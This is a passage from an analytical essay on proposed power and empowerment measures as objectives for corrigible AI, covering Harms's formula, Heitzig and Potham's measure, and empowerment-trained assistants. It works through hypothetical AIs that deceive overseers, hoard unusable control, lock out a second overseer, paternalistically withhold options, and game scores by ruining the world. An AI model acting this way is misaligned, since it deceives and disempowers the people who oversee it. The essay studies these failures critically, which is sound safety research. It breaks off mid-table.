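The 2025 version gives an example of an AI misleading people. Two people can each cooperate or defect. If both defect, each has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching her goal, and if both cooperate, each has a 3 in 4 chance. If only one defects, she is certain to succeed and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. When each correctly predicts the other's choice, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the AI can decide what they believe and makes each think the other will defect, each cooperates, because a 1 in 3 chance is better than 1 in 6. Both then have a 3 in 4 chance.

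The AI prefers this result. With ζ = 2, correct beliefs leave one person at 0 bits and the other at −3.17, while the false ones leave both at −0.83. Beliefs enter the formula only through their effect on success, so the formula doesn't penalise a useful falsehood. If the two people were on a committee overseeing the AI, the AI could have a reason to keep each of them wrong about the other. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI's own model predicts. This would also give the AI a reason to share that model, but the penalty would cover only beliefs about other people's behaviour.

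An AI could also gain power that its principal can't use. In another example from the 2025 version, the AI opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The AI gives the principal those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the remaining switches, the AI flips them. The principal's power rises with every box, but the AI's rises faster. The same thing happens in research if an AI explains whatever findings it can but also produces some that only it can understand.

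Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when people's power is rising too, but it probably is for an overseer. The AI calculates her attainment probabilities from its prediction of what it will do, so these probabilities can stay high while it accumulates switches, as long as it predicts that it won't use them against her. If that prediction is wrong, she has few means of her own to respond.

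The measure can also make an AI protective in ways that an overseer might not accept. The 2025 version considers a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. If she can otherwise reach 100 goals and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI withholds the pill unless the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to this, but the same reasoning applies to any option that could greatly reduce her later power, whereas Harms wanted a corrigible AI to leave its principal able to make bad choices.

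Heitzig and Potham also worry that people might come to depend on the AI, and they suggest making it plan for its own failure.

### The evidence so far

The only experiment is in the 2025 version. A simulated person on a small grid wanted to reach a particular square, but a locked door stood in the way, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned a model of how she would move towards each one, and then learned to increase her long-term power, with ζ = 2. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

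The last step is encouraging, because a robot standing in the doorway would have blocked her as effectively as the lock. But the experiment used a single map, and it reveals little about how the measure handles human limits. Opening a door to new squares would also raise channel capacity or average optimal value, and Heitzig and Potham do not compare their robot with one that maximized either. The person faced no unfamiliar controls, long menus or stop button. The experiment shows that an AI can learn helpful behaviour from the score in a very small world, but it tests none of the propositions that distinguish this measure from the idealized ones.

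The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It promises a companion paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation and on testing it empirically, but that paper doesn't appear to have come out yet. The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a separate project on how the measures relate mathematically. It mentions another manuscript on what an AI would do if it maximized each measure, including how the AI could raise an attainment score by manipulating which goals count. Heitzig and Potham say the most important next step is for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

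## Harms's formula: power as the influence of values through actions

An AI that worked out what its principal wanted and delivered it, regardless of what she told it to do, could get a top score on Turner's average. Max Harms tried to write a formula that gives such an AI no credit. He published it in his 2024 sequence of essays on corrigibility, intending it to express his English definition in mathematics. He abandoned it in 2025 after finding that maximizing it could give an AI a reason to ruin the world.

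### The formula term by term

Harms counts a person as powerful if her values shape the world through her deliberate actions. In an early attempt to measure this, he compared how good the world is for her when she acts with how good it is when she does nothing. He then imagined an AI that watches her body language, waits for her to take any action, and then rearranges the world to suit her. She would do much better by acting than by doing nothing, but it wouldn't matter which action she took.

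His published formula therefore compares two actions, and it separates the values behind an action from the values the person has when the world responds to it:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here x is the environment, which includes the AI and everything else that affects her. To calculate the score, we go through these steps:

1. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, from a fixed distribution Q. We use v to judge every result.
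2. For the positive term, draw an action a that she might take if she held v. Then draw the result d that would follow if she took this action while really holding v′.
3. For the subtracted term, draw an action a′ that she might take if she held v′, and the result d′ that would follow, again while she holds v′.

This is a bounded measure because the actions come from a model of how she actually behaves, including her mistakes. Both terms assume a world in which she holds v′, so an AI that reads her values directly sees v′ both times. The terms can differ only if the AI responds to her actions. Harms describes the positive term as a test of whether the world would still turn out well according to v if the action that suits v had been a mistake.

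### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's main example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time.

She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 64.5%, and cake or broccoli with probability 17.75% each. The positive term is

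0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

For the subtracted term, someone with randomly drawn values places the order. Each food is equally likely to be that person's favourite, and so equally likely to arrive. The result is worth an average of (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3 by Alice's own values. The difference is about 31. Harms calls this local power because it uses one particular set of values for v. Averaged over all the values Alice might have, her power is about 23.

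| Servants | Average value to Alice of the meal she gets | Positive term | Subtracted term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her body language, ignore her orders and always bring her favourite | 80 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row feed her best but leave her with no power. They act the same way whatever she orders, so the score is the same whether her order reflects her own values or someone else's.

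Even with perfectly obedient servants, Alice loses 10 points through her own mistakes, since she would score 66.7 if she always ordered pizza. An AI could recover some of those points by putting pictures on the menu or asking her to confirm her order.

One reader asked why the AI wouldn't push Alice into ordering whatever is easiest to supply. Harms replied that if she says "pizza" regardless of her values, the formula's two terms are equal and her power is zero. The formula therefore penalizes at least one kind of manipulation, in which the AI dictates what she does.

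The hotel guest with the crossed pipes also gets a sensible score. If the right temperature is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, her power is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 with ordinary plumbing and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 with the pipes crossed. A negative score means she would do better if someone with random tastes chose the tap.

For the panel example, we give each principal a value of 1 for her goal and 0 for everything else. The positive term is then her average chance of reaching her goal. The subtracted term is 1/16, because an outcome chosen to suit someone else's goal has a one-in-sixteen chance of suiting hers too. So

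old panel: 6/16 − 1/16 = 5/16,

new panel: 5/16 − 1/16 = 4/16.

If the AI responds only to the buttons, the subtracted term is the same for every panel with these sixteen goals. Harms's formula therefore ranks these panels in the same order as Turner's average, and an AI has the same reasons to write labels and partial explanations under either measure.

### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

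If v and v′ were drawn from the AI's best estimate of what the principal values, the AI could raise the score by changing her values. Suppose all sixteen buttons have labels and she is equally likely to want either of two outcomes. Her power would be 1 − 1/2 = 8/16. If the AI made her equally likely to want any of the sixteen outcomes, her power would rise to 15/16. Harms remarks that designing an AI to make our values more random is a really bad idea.

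When a person's power is negative, the AI would gain by making her values more predictable instead. If it made the guest with the crossed pipes want only hot water, v and v′ would always be the same, and her score would rise from −0.4 to 0.

With Q fixed in advance, neither trick works. In simple examples, Q can weight all values equally, but most realistic settings have infinitely many possible sets of values, so Harms gives more weight to simpler ones. He admits this is somewhat arbitrary. A reader suggested learning which short-term goals people tend to have and using those in place of Q, which would put less weight on goals that nobody holds.

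Because Q is fixed, the AI also ignores any evidence about what its principal will want. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's AI with its pause and destroy buttons, it has to keep her orders effective however unlikely she is to give them.

### The penalty for changed values

A power score alone doesn't tell the AI how much difference its own behaviour makes. Harms defines the empowerment of a policy π as

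empowerment(π) = E[power under π] − E[power under π₀],

where π₀ is a baseline in which the AI does nothing. On the panel, the AI's empowerment is 4/16 − 5/16 = −1/16.

Fixing Q removes the AI's incentive to change people's values in order to shift the distribution, but it still has no reason to preserve those values. Suppose a treatment would make the principal much better at choosing buttons but also replace everything she cares about. An AI maximizing empowerment would give it to her, because the formula calculates her power using values drawn from Q, not her actual values.

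So Harms multiplies empowerment by a measure of how similar her values are to what they would have been:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the AI's estimate of her values if it follows policy π. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two estimates are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms suggests using e^(−D) for sim, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

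Suppose the principal would be equally likely to prefer either of two careers if the AI did nothing, but 90% likely to prefer the first after a conversation with it. D is about 0.37 and the similarity about 0.69, so the AI would have the conversation only if doing so increased her empowerment by more than about 44%. The penalty would be the same whether the AI tricked her or helped her think.

Harms also writes a separate formula for manipulation:

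manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

This is zero only if the AI leaves her values as they would have been and doesn't reduce her power. Replacing her panel without changing her values would count as 1/16 of a unit of manipulation. The career conversation would count as about 0.44 units, even if it made her more powerful. Harms intended manipulation to combine disempowerment with changed values, but this formula counts either one alone as manipulation.

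Multiplying the two factors is a problem when empowerment is negative, because lowering the similarity then raises the score. On the new panel, the AI's corrigibility score is −1/16. If the AI also changed the principal's values enough to halve the similarity, its score would rise to −1/32. An AI that could find the best policy would avoid both policies, since doing nothing scores 0. But an AI that could only compare two harmful policies might choose the one that also changes the principal's values.

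Harms said from the start that the similarity factor was too restrictive. It discourages an AI from discussing the history of philosophy and might even lead the AI to brainwash its principal into forgetting what she had learned.

A further problem came up in the comments on his essay. If other people are trying to manipulate the principal, they would succeed in the baseline where the AI does nothing, so by protecting her the AI makes her values differ from the baseline and lowers its own score. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't safely build her a fortress to keep the manipulators out, and that in the extreme case it might manipulate her on their behalf. He also described a baseline in which people notice that the AI does nothing, switch it off and build a replacement that changes their values. The first AI would then have an incentive to imitate what its replacement would have done.

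He suggested shortening the comparison. Suppose a random device has a tiny chance of freezing the AI for one minute. If the baseline is that minute of inaction, the principal's values in it are roughly the ones she has now. The AI could then build the fortress when she asked, even though over the years her values would end up very different from what they would have been without it.

The commenter's main objection was to the whole approach. Corrigibility had seemed attractive because it promised to spare designers from having to understand human values. But an AI can't avoid manipulating people's values unless someone can say which changes count as manipulation, and the commenter had seen essentially no progress on this in years. Harms conceded that his formula requires the AI to form a rough idea of human values so that it can avoid disturbing them. He maintained, correctly, that designers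 still don't have to supply a complete account of those values in advance, but the AI would have to work out the rest itself.

Another commenter proposed allowing the AI a normal amount of influence for each instruction. An AI asked to teach someone philosophy could change her views as much as a typical lesson would, without steering her or trying to keep her opinions fixed. Harms thought this promising but pointed out that the AI might misuse that influence. If a propagandist were willing to pay the AI to give the principal certain opinions, it could use all of its approved influence to promote them.

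### Orders, shutdown and the passage of time

Harms tested the formula on the three-step shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, the principal acts, and the AI responds. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the principal wants it to shut down. It doesn't shut down at the first step, because it would then be unable to respond to any other order. Instead, it helps her express what she wants and waits for her to act. If she tells it to shut down, it does, because obeying her is how her action makes a difference.

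This works only if the scenario ends there. The AI in the original problem has useful work to do before anyone presses the button, so the principal must be able to give one order and later replace it. Harms first handled this by calculating a corrigibility score for the principal at each moment and averaging the scores.

The average gives bad results. If the principal asks for paperclips on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, the AI still has a reason to serve her Monday self, and later orders can't remove that reason. If she tells the AI to shut down on Monday, obeying deprives all her later selves of a powerful servant, so the AI may refuse.

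Harms answered by giving most of the weight to the present, as best the AI can tell when that is. One reader worried that an AI loyal only to the principal as she is today would modify itself to keep serving that version of her tomorrow. Harms expected the formula to prevent this in most cases, because it depends on what people with different values would do. He agreed that it could fail if only people who valued nothing but paperclips would ever say "make paperclips". The order would then imply that the speaker wants paperclips forever, even if that meant losing the ability to change her mind.

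### What the subtracted term rewards

Harms subtracted the second term so that a person whose actions have no effect would score zero. But the AI can also raise the score by lowering that term.

For example, suppose the servants spoil all the food, making every dish worth 10 points less to Alice. Both terms fall by 10 and her local power is still about 31, so the AI receives no penalty for the spoiled food.

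In 2025, Harms found something much worse. He assumed that the principal's action reveals exactly which values lie behind it, and that the AI can produce any result it likes. Let f(u, w) be the result the AI produces when she holds values u and her action reveals values w. The formula becomes

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

If v and v′ are the same, the difference is zero whatever the AI does. If they differ, the positive term depends only on what the AI does when her action doesn't match her values, and the subtracted term only on what it does when they match. The AI scores best by serving the revealed values when there is a mismatch, and by making the result as bad as possible, according to as many other values as possible, when there is a match.

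Because real people mostly act on the values they have, the AI would behave well in the imagined cases that raise its score and badly in the cases that actually happen. Harms gives the example of an AI that makes itself incorrigible and turns as much of the universe as it can into garbage.

For example, suppose the principal has a panel of sixteen labelled buttons and the AI can also read her goal directly. Reaching her goal is worth 1, any of the other fifteen outcomes is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1 whatever her goal is. An obedient AI scores 1 − 1/16 = 15/16. Now suppose the AI ruins the world when she presses the button for her own goal and obeys when she presses any other. In the positive term, her real goal matches the button by chance one time in sixteen, so the average is (15 × 1 − 1)/16 = 14/16. In the subtracted term, she always presses the button for her own goal, so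 the AI always ruins the world and the average is −1. This AI scores 14/16 − (−1) = 30/16, twice the obedient AI's score.

The AI in this example never gives her what she wants.

Harms had noticed a milder form of the problem in 2024. An AI can increase the difference by carrying out each order in a way that people with other values would hate. If she asks for outcome nine and the AI delivers it in a way that ruins the world in the eyes of everyone who wanted one of the other fifteen, the score is again 30/16. She gets what she asked for, but would be appalled if she later changed her mind. The AI doesn't even need to read her goal to do this. Harms wrote at the time that he wasn't sure how worried to be.

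No policy can score above 30/16 here, because matching pairs always contribute 0 and every other pair contributes at most 2. So the formula gives the same score to an AI that serves her spitefully and one that ruins everything.

### Two attempted repairs

Harms considered two ways to fix the formula. The obvious one is to drop the subtracted term:

power′ = E[v(d)].

The other keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, v*, for the principal to hold while the world responds to a′:

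power* = E[v(d)] − E[v(d*)], with d* drawn from P(D | x, v*, a′).

The values she holds are then unrelated to her action in both terms, so the AI can no longer save its bad behaviour for the term that counts against it. These are the scores for the three AIs on the labelled panel:

| What the AI does | Original formula | No subtraction | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every button | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
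| Ruins the world if the button matches her goal, otherwise obeys | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Obeys in a way that people with other goals hate | 1.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

With either repair, ruining the world scores lower than obeying. But Harms didn't think either was good enough.

Harms objects to removing the subtraction because the AI would then gain by satisfying common values whenever the principal's action is unclear. Suppose she mumbles an order, and gathering more resources would help satisfy most of the values it could express. The AI might gather them until she explains herself. It would still have a reason to give her a clear way to express herself, but Harms found its behaviour in the meantime worrying. In the original formula, a result that comes about whatever she says adds equally to both terms, so it cancels out.

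The version with a third set of values still has a minus sign, and the last row of the table shows that it still rewards spite. Harms himself objects that this version is more complex and doesn't capture the idea of power cleanly. He also warns against reading it as a way to stop the AI from knowing what its principal values. If designers choose a policy in a model where the AI can't see the principal's values, then run it in a world where the AI can see them, nobody knows what the AI will do. They would have to teach the AI to ignore her values, not just assume that it doesn't know them.

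Both repairs have another weakness, which Harms doesn't discuss. They give very little weight to how the AI behaves when her action matches her values, which is the usual case in real life. On the panel, such a match comes up one time in sixteen, and an AI that ruined the world in those cases would lower its score by only about 6% of the whole range from −1 to 1. With millions of possible values, the loss would be so tiny that a small error in the AI's calculations could outweigh it.

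### Abandoning the formula

Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He discovered the fault while working on a toy problem at another forum user's request. None of the researchers who had read the essay seemed to have noticed it. However, he thought few had checked the mathematics closely, and as far as he knew, no colleague at his institute had examined it seriously. He concluded that people should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values.

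Harms had never proposed training an AI on the formula. In the 2024 essay, he described it as certainly wrong and said it would take too much computation for any realistic system. He recommended training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour instead, because he trusted people's ability to notice subtle failures in concrete cases more than he trusted an equation. The commenter who had objected to the value penalty asked how anyone would collect examples of non-manipulation without first agreeing on what manipulation is. Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a narrow set of tasks and training the AI to be passive everywhere else.

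Nobody has shown that examples would do better. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work, such as training runs or benchmarks, had followed from his proposal.

He still considers corrigibility the most promising target, but in his 2025 essay he is less optimistic about reaching it by trial and error. He had hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults. He now points out that a small improvement in corrigibility might require a completely different kind of mind. He compares the developers to engineers whose new engine makes a grinding noise. They change parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there, and they normally find out by running the engine. With a very capable AI, that test could be catastrophic. With a good theory, the developers would know what else to check, so losing the formula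 makes trial and error harder too.

### Which faults come from modelling a limited principal

The incentive to ruin the world doesn't depend on the principal's limits. The calculation on the labelled panel assumed that she never makes a mistake, but if she presses a wrong button one time in ten, the ruinous policy still scores twice as much as obedience (1.68 against 0.84). The AI would then ruin the world nine times in ten and carry out her mistakes the rest of the time. An idealized measure with the same subtraction would have the same fault. Turner's average is a bounded measure without the subtraction, and it doesn't have the fault.

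The problem with using inaction as a baseline would also arise for a principal without limits, because it affects any comparison with a world in which the AI does nothing.

The incentive to give her the treatment that replaces her values comes from modelling her as she is. If Harms had modelled her as always choosing perfectly, making her better at choosing wouldn't raise the score, and the AI would have no reason to alter her mind for that purpose. Because the formula includes her actual behaviour, the AI can raise the score by changing that behaviour. Harms added the similarity factor to stop this, so the factor's problems result indirectly from using a realistic model. The problem of the mumbled order also arises only if the principal can't always make herself clear.

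Another fault appears only when a realistic model of the principal is combined with a simple average. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's measure is indifferent between four buttons and 91 for a Boltzmann-rational principal with β = 3. If there are 91 possible outcomes, Harms's formula gives 0.03 for the four buttons and 0.17 for the 91, because it adds up her chances of success without weighting reliable ones more heavily. An AI maximizing this formula would never stop adding buttons. The extra buttons would do no harm to a principal who makes no mistakes, but with 91 buttons this one would fail to stop the AI more than four times in five.

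## Measuring the information that people's actions actually carry

Another bounded measure uses the same mutual information as channel capacity, but calculates it for the way the principal actually behaves. It doesn't require a fixed distribution over values, as Harms's formula does, or a list of goals and a prediction of how the principal would pursue each one, as Heitzig and Potham's does. An AI can estimate it by watching the principal, and researchers have already used it to train assistants, including language models that help people write code.

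### What she does, not what she could do

The new measure, effective empowerment, is channel capacity without the maximization. It is I(A; S) with p(a) set to her own behaviour.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), a paper on how artificial agents learn skills, calls channel capacity "potential empowerment" and notes that recent papers don't always distinguish it from effective empowerment.

Suppose a principal with the old panel of six buttons presses one of them 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. Her channel capacity is still 2.58 bits, but her presses carry only 0.70 bits because anyone could guess most of them. Her actions cannot carry more information than the uncertainty about what she will do, so I(A; S) is at most H(A).

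Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximize

E[Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)], summed over all steps t,

where aₜ is the person's action, sₜ is the present state and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. With γ = 0.9, that time is about ten steps ahead on average. The sum gives the assistant a reason to prepare for later steps. In a test where it simply took whichever action scored best at once, it did much worse.

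The assistant doesn't know the person's policy, so it can only estimate this score. It does this by learning to tell states that really followed a given moment from states elsewhere in its experience, once using the person's action and once without it. If the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action carried a lot of information and the assistant gets a high reward.

### When information guarantees reward

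Myers and colleagues give a theorem that connects this score to what the person wants. If E is her effective empowerment and J is her average reward over many possible goals, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

so a high score would guarantee some minimum reward. The theorem assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, that her possible reward functions are spread evenly, that every state of the world always remains reachable, and that the measure looks far enough ahead.

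Two of these assumptions exclude cases that matter for oversight. The principal with the new panel isn't Boltzmann-rational, because she is no more likely to press the right unfamiliar button than any of the other eleven. The theorem also assumes that every state remains reachable, so it doesn't cover an AI that permanently erases its logs.

The proof also has a doubtful step, which applies a worst-case bound to her average reward. Suppose she makes one choice with β = 1 between two options, one worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the one worth 1. Her choice carries 0.16 bits of information about which option she wants, but the step would allow at most 0.10. A looser bound does hold for a single Boltzmann-rational choice among options with values between 0 and 1, where the information in bits is at most about 1.44β times the average reward.

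Even if a bound of this kind were correct, more information would not necessarily mean more reward, because the guaranteed minimum can rise while the reward she actually gets falls.

### More information, fewer goals reached

This happens in the panel example, where she presses every button equally often on both panels. The information from action to outcome therefore equals the channel capacity and rises from 2.58 bits to 4, with her guesses counted in full.

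The new panel increases the variety of outcomes, H(S), without making them harder to predict from the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an agent can score well by staying in a small area with many states it can switch between. As with the board of seven switches, this variety may not matter to anyone.

Measuring the information from her goal to the outcome might seem to solve this, because random presses would then carry nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues sort measures of this kind partly by which two variables they connect, and their own measure connects the goal to the course of events. For a single press on the panel, the information from goal G to outcome S is

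old panel: H(S) − H(S | G) = 2.58 − (10/16) × 2.58 = 0.97 bits,

new panel: H(S) − H(S | G) = 4 − (12/16) × 3.58 = 1.31 bits.

The information her actions carry about her goal also rises, although her chance of reaching that goal falls from 6/16 to 5/16. On the old panel, when no button serves her goal, she presses one that she would also press if she wanted its outcome. An observer who sees the outcome can therefore be only 6/16 sure that she wanted it. On the new panel, the four outcomes she recognizes occur only when she wants them, so each one reveals her goal. Any other outcome at least shows that her goal is one of the remaining twelve.

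| | Action to outcome | Goal to outcome | Chance of reaching her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old panel | 2.58 bits | 0.97 bits | 6/16 |
| New panel, nothing explained | 4 bits | 1.31 bits | 5/16 |
| New panel, every button labelled correctly | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16/16 |
| New panel, every label on the wrong button | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| New panel, pressed completely at random | 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 |

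In the fourth row, she trusts the labels and always gets an outcome she didn't want. The information is preserved, as it was when the plumber crossed the hotel guest's pipes, because the same goal always leads to the same wrong outcome.

The goal version has advantages. Labelling the buttons correctly raises it from 1.31 bits to 4, and sorting the twelve unfamiliar buttons into pairs raises it to 3.25, but neither changes the action version. A low score also rules out reliable success. With sixteen equally likely goals, succeeding nine times in ten requires the outcome to carry at least 3.14 bits about her goal. But an AI that reliably does something other than what she wants can score just as high as one that does what she wants.

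### Assistants for simulated players

Myers and colleagues used the action version. They first tested it in Du and colleagues' gridworld, where an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did about as well as Du's but learned more slowly. On harder grids with up to ten blocks, it earned much more reward than Du's, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

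They then used Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together. The simulated partner was a program trained to imitate recorded play. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
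| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment beat the random one by 21% to 40%. It also learned to follow its partner's lead. In one kitchen, it waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full.

Myers and colleagues blame the poor results of Du and colleagues' method on the difficulty of scaling it to complicated environments. The method might also suit cooking badly because it rewards varied end positions, while a cook has to repeat the same few steps. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

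These results show that information and reward can rise together when the person understands the controls. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner found some similar evidence for language models acting on their own, where a model's effective empowerment was closely correlated with its success at web tasks. None of these studies tested a person using controls she didn't understand.

### When to stop and hand back control

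Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to coding assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common complaint that a programmer accepts a long block of code, then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision.

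Their rule uses programs that someone has already written. It picks a random point in a program and asks how much of the following text an assistant should have supplied. A language model π̂ estimates how likely that text is, and the rule takes the largest number i of tokens (words or pieces of words) for which

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

The whole completion must have a probability above 2^(−η). The simulations used an η of 0.32, which sets the limit at about 80%. If three tokens have a probability of 95% each, the completion has a probability of 86%. Adding a fourth token with a probability of 50% would lower the total to 43%, so the rule stops after three. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on the completions the rule selected, so that it learned to stop at similar places.

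The rule relates to empowerment through H(A), the upper limit on the information an action can carry. Here, A is the next token the programmer would write, and the rule uses −log₂ π̂ as a rough estimate of H(A). If the next token is easy to predict, it can carry little information about the rest of the program, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it.

A token, such as a variable name, can be hard to predict and still carry little information about the program. So the rule may hand control back to her at points where nothing important depends on her choice.

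The method can also leave the AI in control when a lot depends on the overseer. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending it to assistants that predict when a person would take an action and take it for her. Suppose an overseer approves 99% of an AI's requests, and the AI applies the rule with η = 0.32. It would approve 22 requests in a row on her behalf before consulting her. By then, there would be about a 20% chance that she would have refused at least one of them, and those rare refusals are the reason for having her oversee the AI.

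### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulations, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues ran this on 554 competitive programming problems, with two different models as the programmer. This table gives the share of problems solved with the new assistant, and with the best of the alternatives they tested:

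| Assistant model | Gemma 27B as programmer | Llama 70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% (best alternative 10.1%) | 21.8% (19.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% (7.0%) | 28.2% (17.0%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% (10.1%) | 24.9% (17.4%) |

The new assistant did best in all six comparisons, but its lead of two percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference because the standard errors are about two points each. According to the paper's summary, the average improvement over an assistant trained on completions chosen without the rule was 192%, but only the most favourable comparisons in its tables come close to that figure.

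Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. Llama, acting as the programmer, accepted more of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from the new assistant, but it solved fewer problems with the untrained one.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants on one of two Python problems, without knowing which assistant was which. One was the new assistant and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

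| | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People accepted a larger share of the new assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person against 21, because it made fewer suggestions.

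People clearly liked an assistant that wrote less, but it is less clear whether they liked it because it stopped at the right places. The study didn't compare it with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions but chose its stopping points some other way. The study also used η = 4, which lowers the required probability from 80% to about 6%, because people in a pilot study had liked that setting. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether the new assistant helped these people solve the problem.

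### Helping one person at another's expense

Other people's actions also affect the score. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person to gridworlds like Du and colleagues'. The assistant served only the first person, the user. The second was a bystander with a separate reward. The two could share a goal square, so one could win without the other losing.

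In one grid, the user started trapped behind boxes. The assistant freed her by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in, although moving aside would have helped the user just as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The bystander lost influence under all four scores that Yang and colleagues tried, including an estimate of effective empowerment, Du and colleagues' method and a count of the states the user could reach.

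Mutual information may explain why freezing a bystander could raise the user's score. A bystander who moves around makes the results of the user's actions harder to predict, which raises H(S | A) and lowers the score. The same applies when two overseers share control of a switch with two settings. If the second overseer reverses the first's choice one time in ten, the first's choices carry 0.53 bits instead of 1, so an AI that served only the first overseer would raise her score by locking the second out.

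Yang and colleagues also generated 110 versions of the hallway grid with different goals. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't significantly change it in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

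Yang and colleagues chose the layouts to make the problem visible, and they say the problem requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Their assistant also didn't measure the information that the user's actual actions carried. It didn't know how she would behave, so it assumed she moved at random, although the simulated people planned paths to their goals. Yang and colleagues call the resulting estimate a lower bound on her effective empowerment, but it can be much too high. For example, the principal who presses one button 90% of the time scores 0.70 bits, but an AI that assumed she pressed at random would estimate 2.58 bits.

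### Rewards for being unpredictable

If the AI measured her real behaviour instead, it could raise her score from 0.70 bits to 2.58 by removing the labels from her six buttons, so that she pressed them at random. The goal version of the measure would penalize this, since her presses would no longer depend on what she wanted. But an AI could raise her score on that version by making her wants more varied. Harms prevented this by fixing the distribution of wants in advance.

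Her score also depends on how well the AI can predict her. If it could predict every action from the current state, her actions would carry no information, however much control she had. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the score. One way would be to avoid learning what she is about to do.

Controls that people rarely use score very low on this measure. If an overseer stops the AI at one step in 1,000, her choice carries at most 0.011 bits per step, however far ahead the AI looks. If she also has a switch between two kinds of background music and uses each setting half the time, that switch carries 1 bit per step. An AI that could keep only one of the two controls working would keep the music switch. Channel capacity, by contrast, counts a stop button in full even when nobody is pressing it.

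The two versions differ on how many options to offer. For a Boltzmann-rational principal with β = 3 and equally likely goals, the action version rises with every extra button, because her presses become more varied. The goal version is highest at nine buttons, when she presses the right one 72% of the time. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the same person would get nineteen buttons and fail almost half the time, so the goal version is more cautious than their measure for this type of error.

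Myers and colleagues add that the score can conflict with goals that close off other options. A family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but we wouldn't want an assistant to discourage people from having children. Similarly, an overseer who decides to shut a project down permanently leaves herself fewer ways to influence what happens next.

The experiments tested only some of these incentives:

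| What the AI would be rewarded for | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| Varied outcomes, whether or not she wants them | Reward rose in Myers and colleagues' games, but nobody faced unfamiliar controls |
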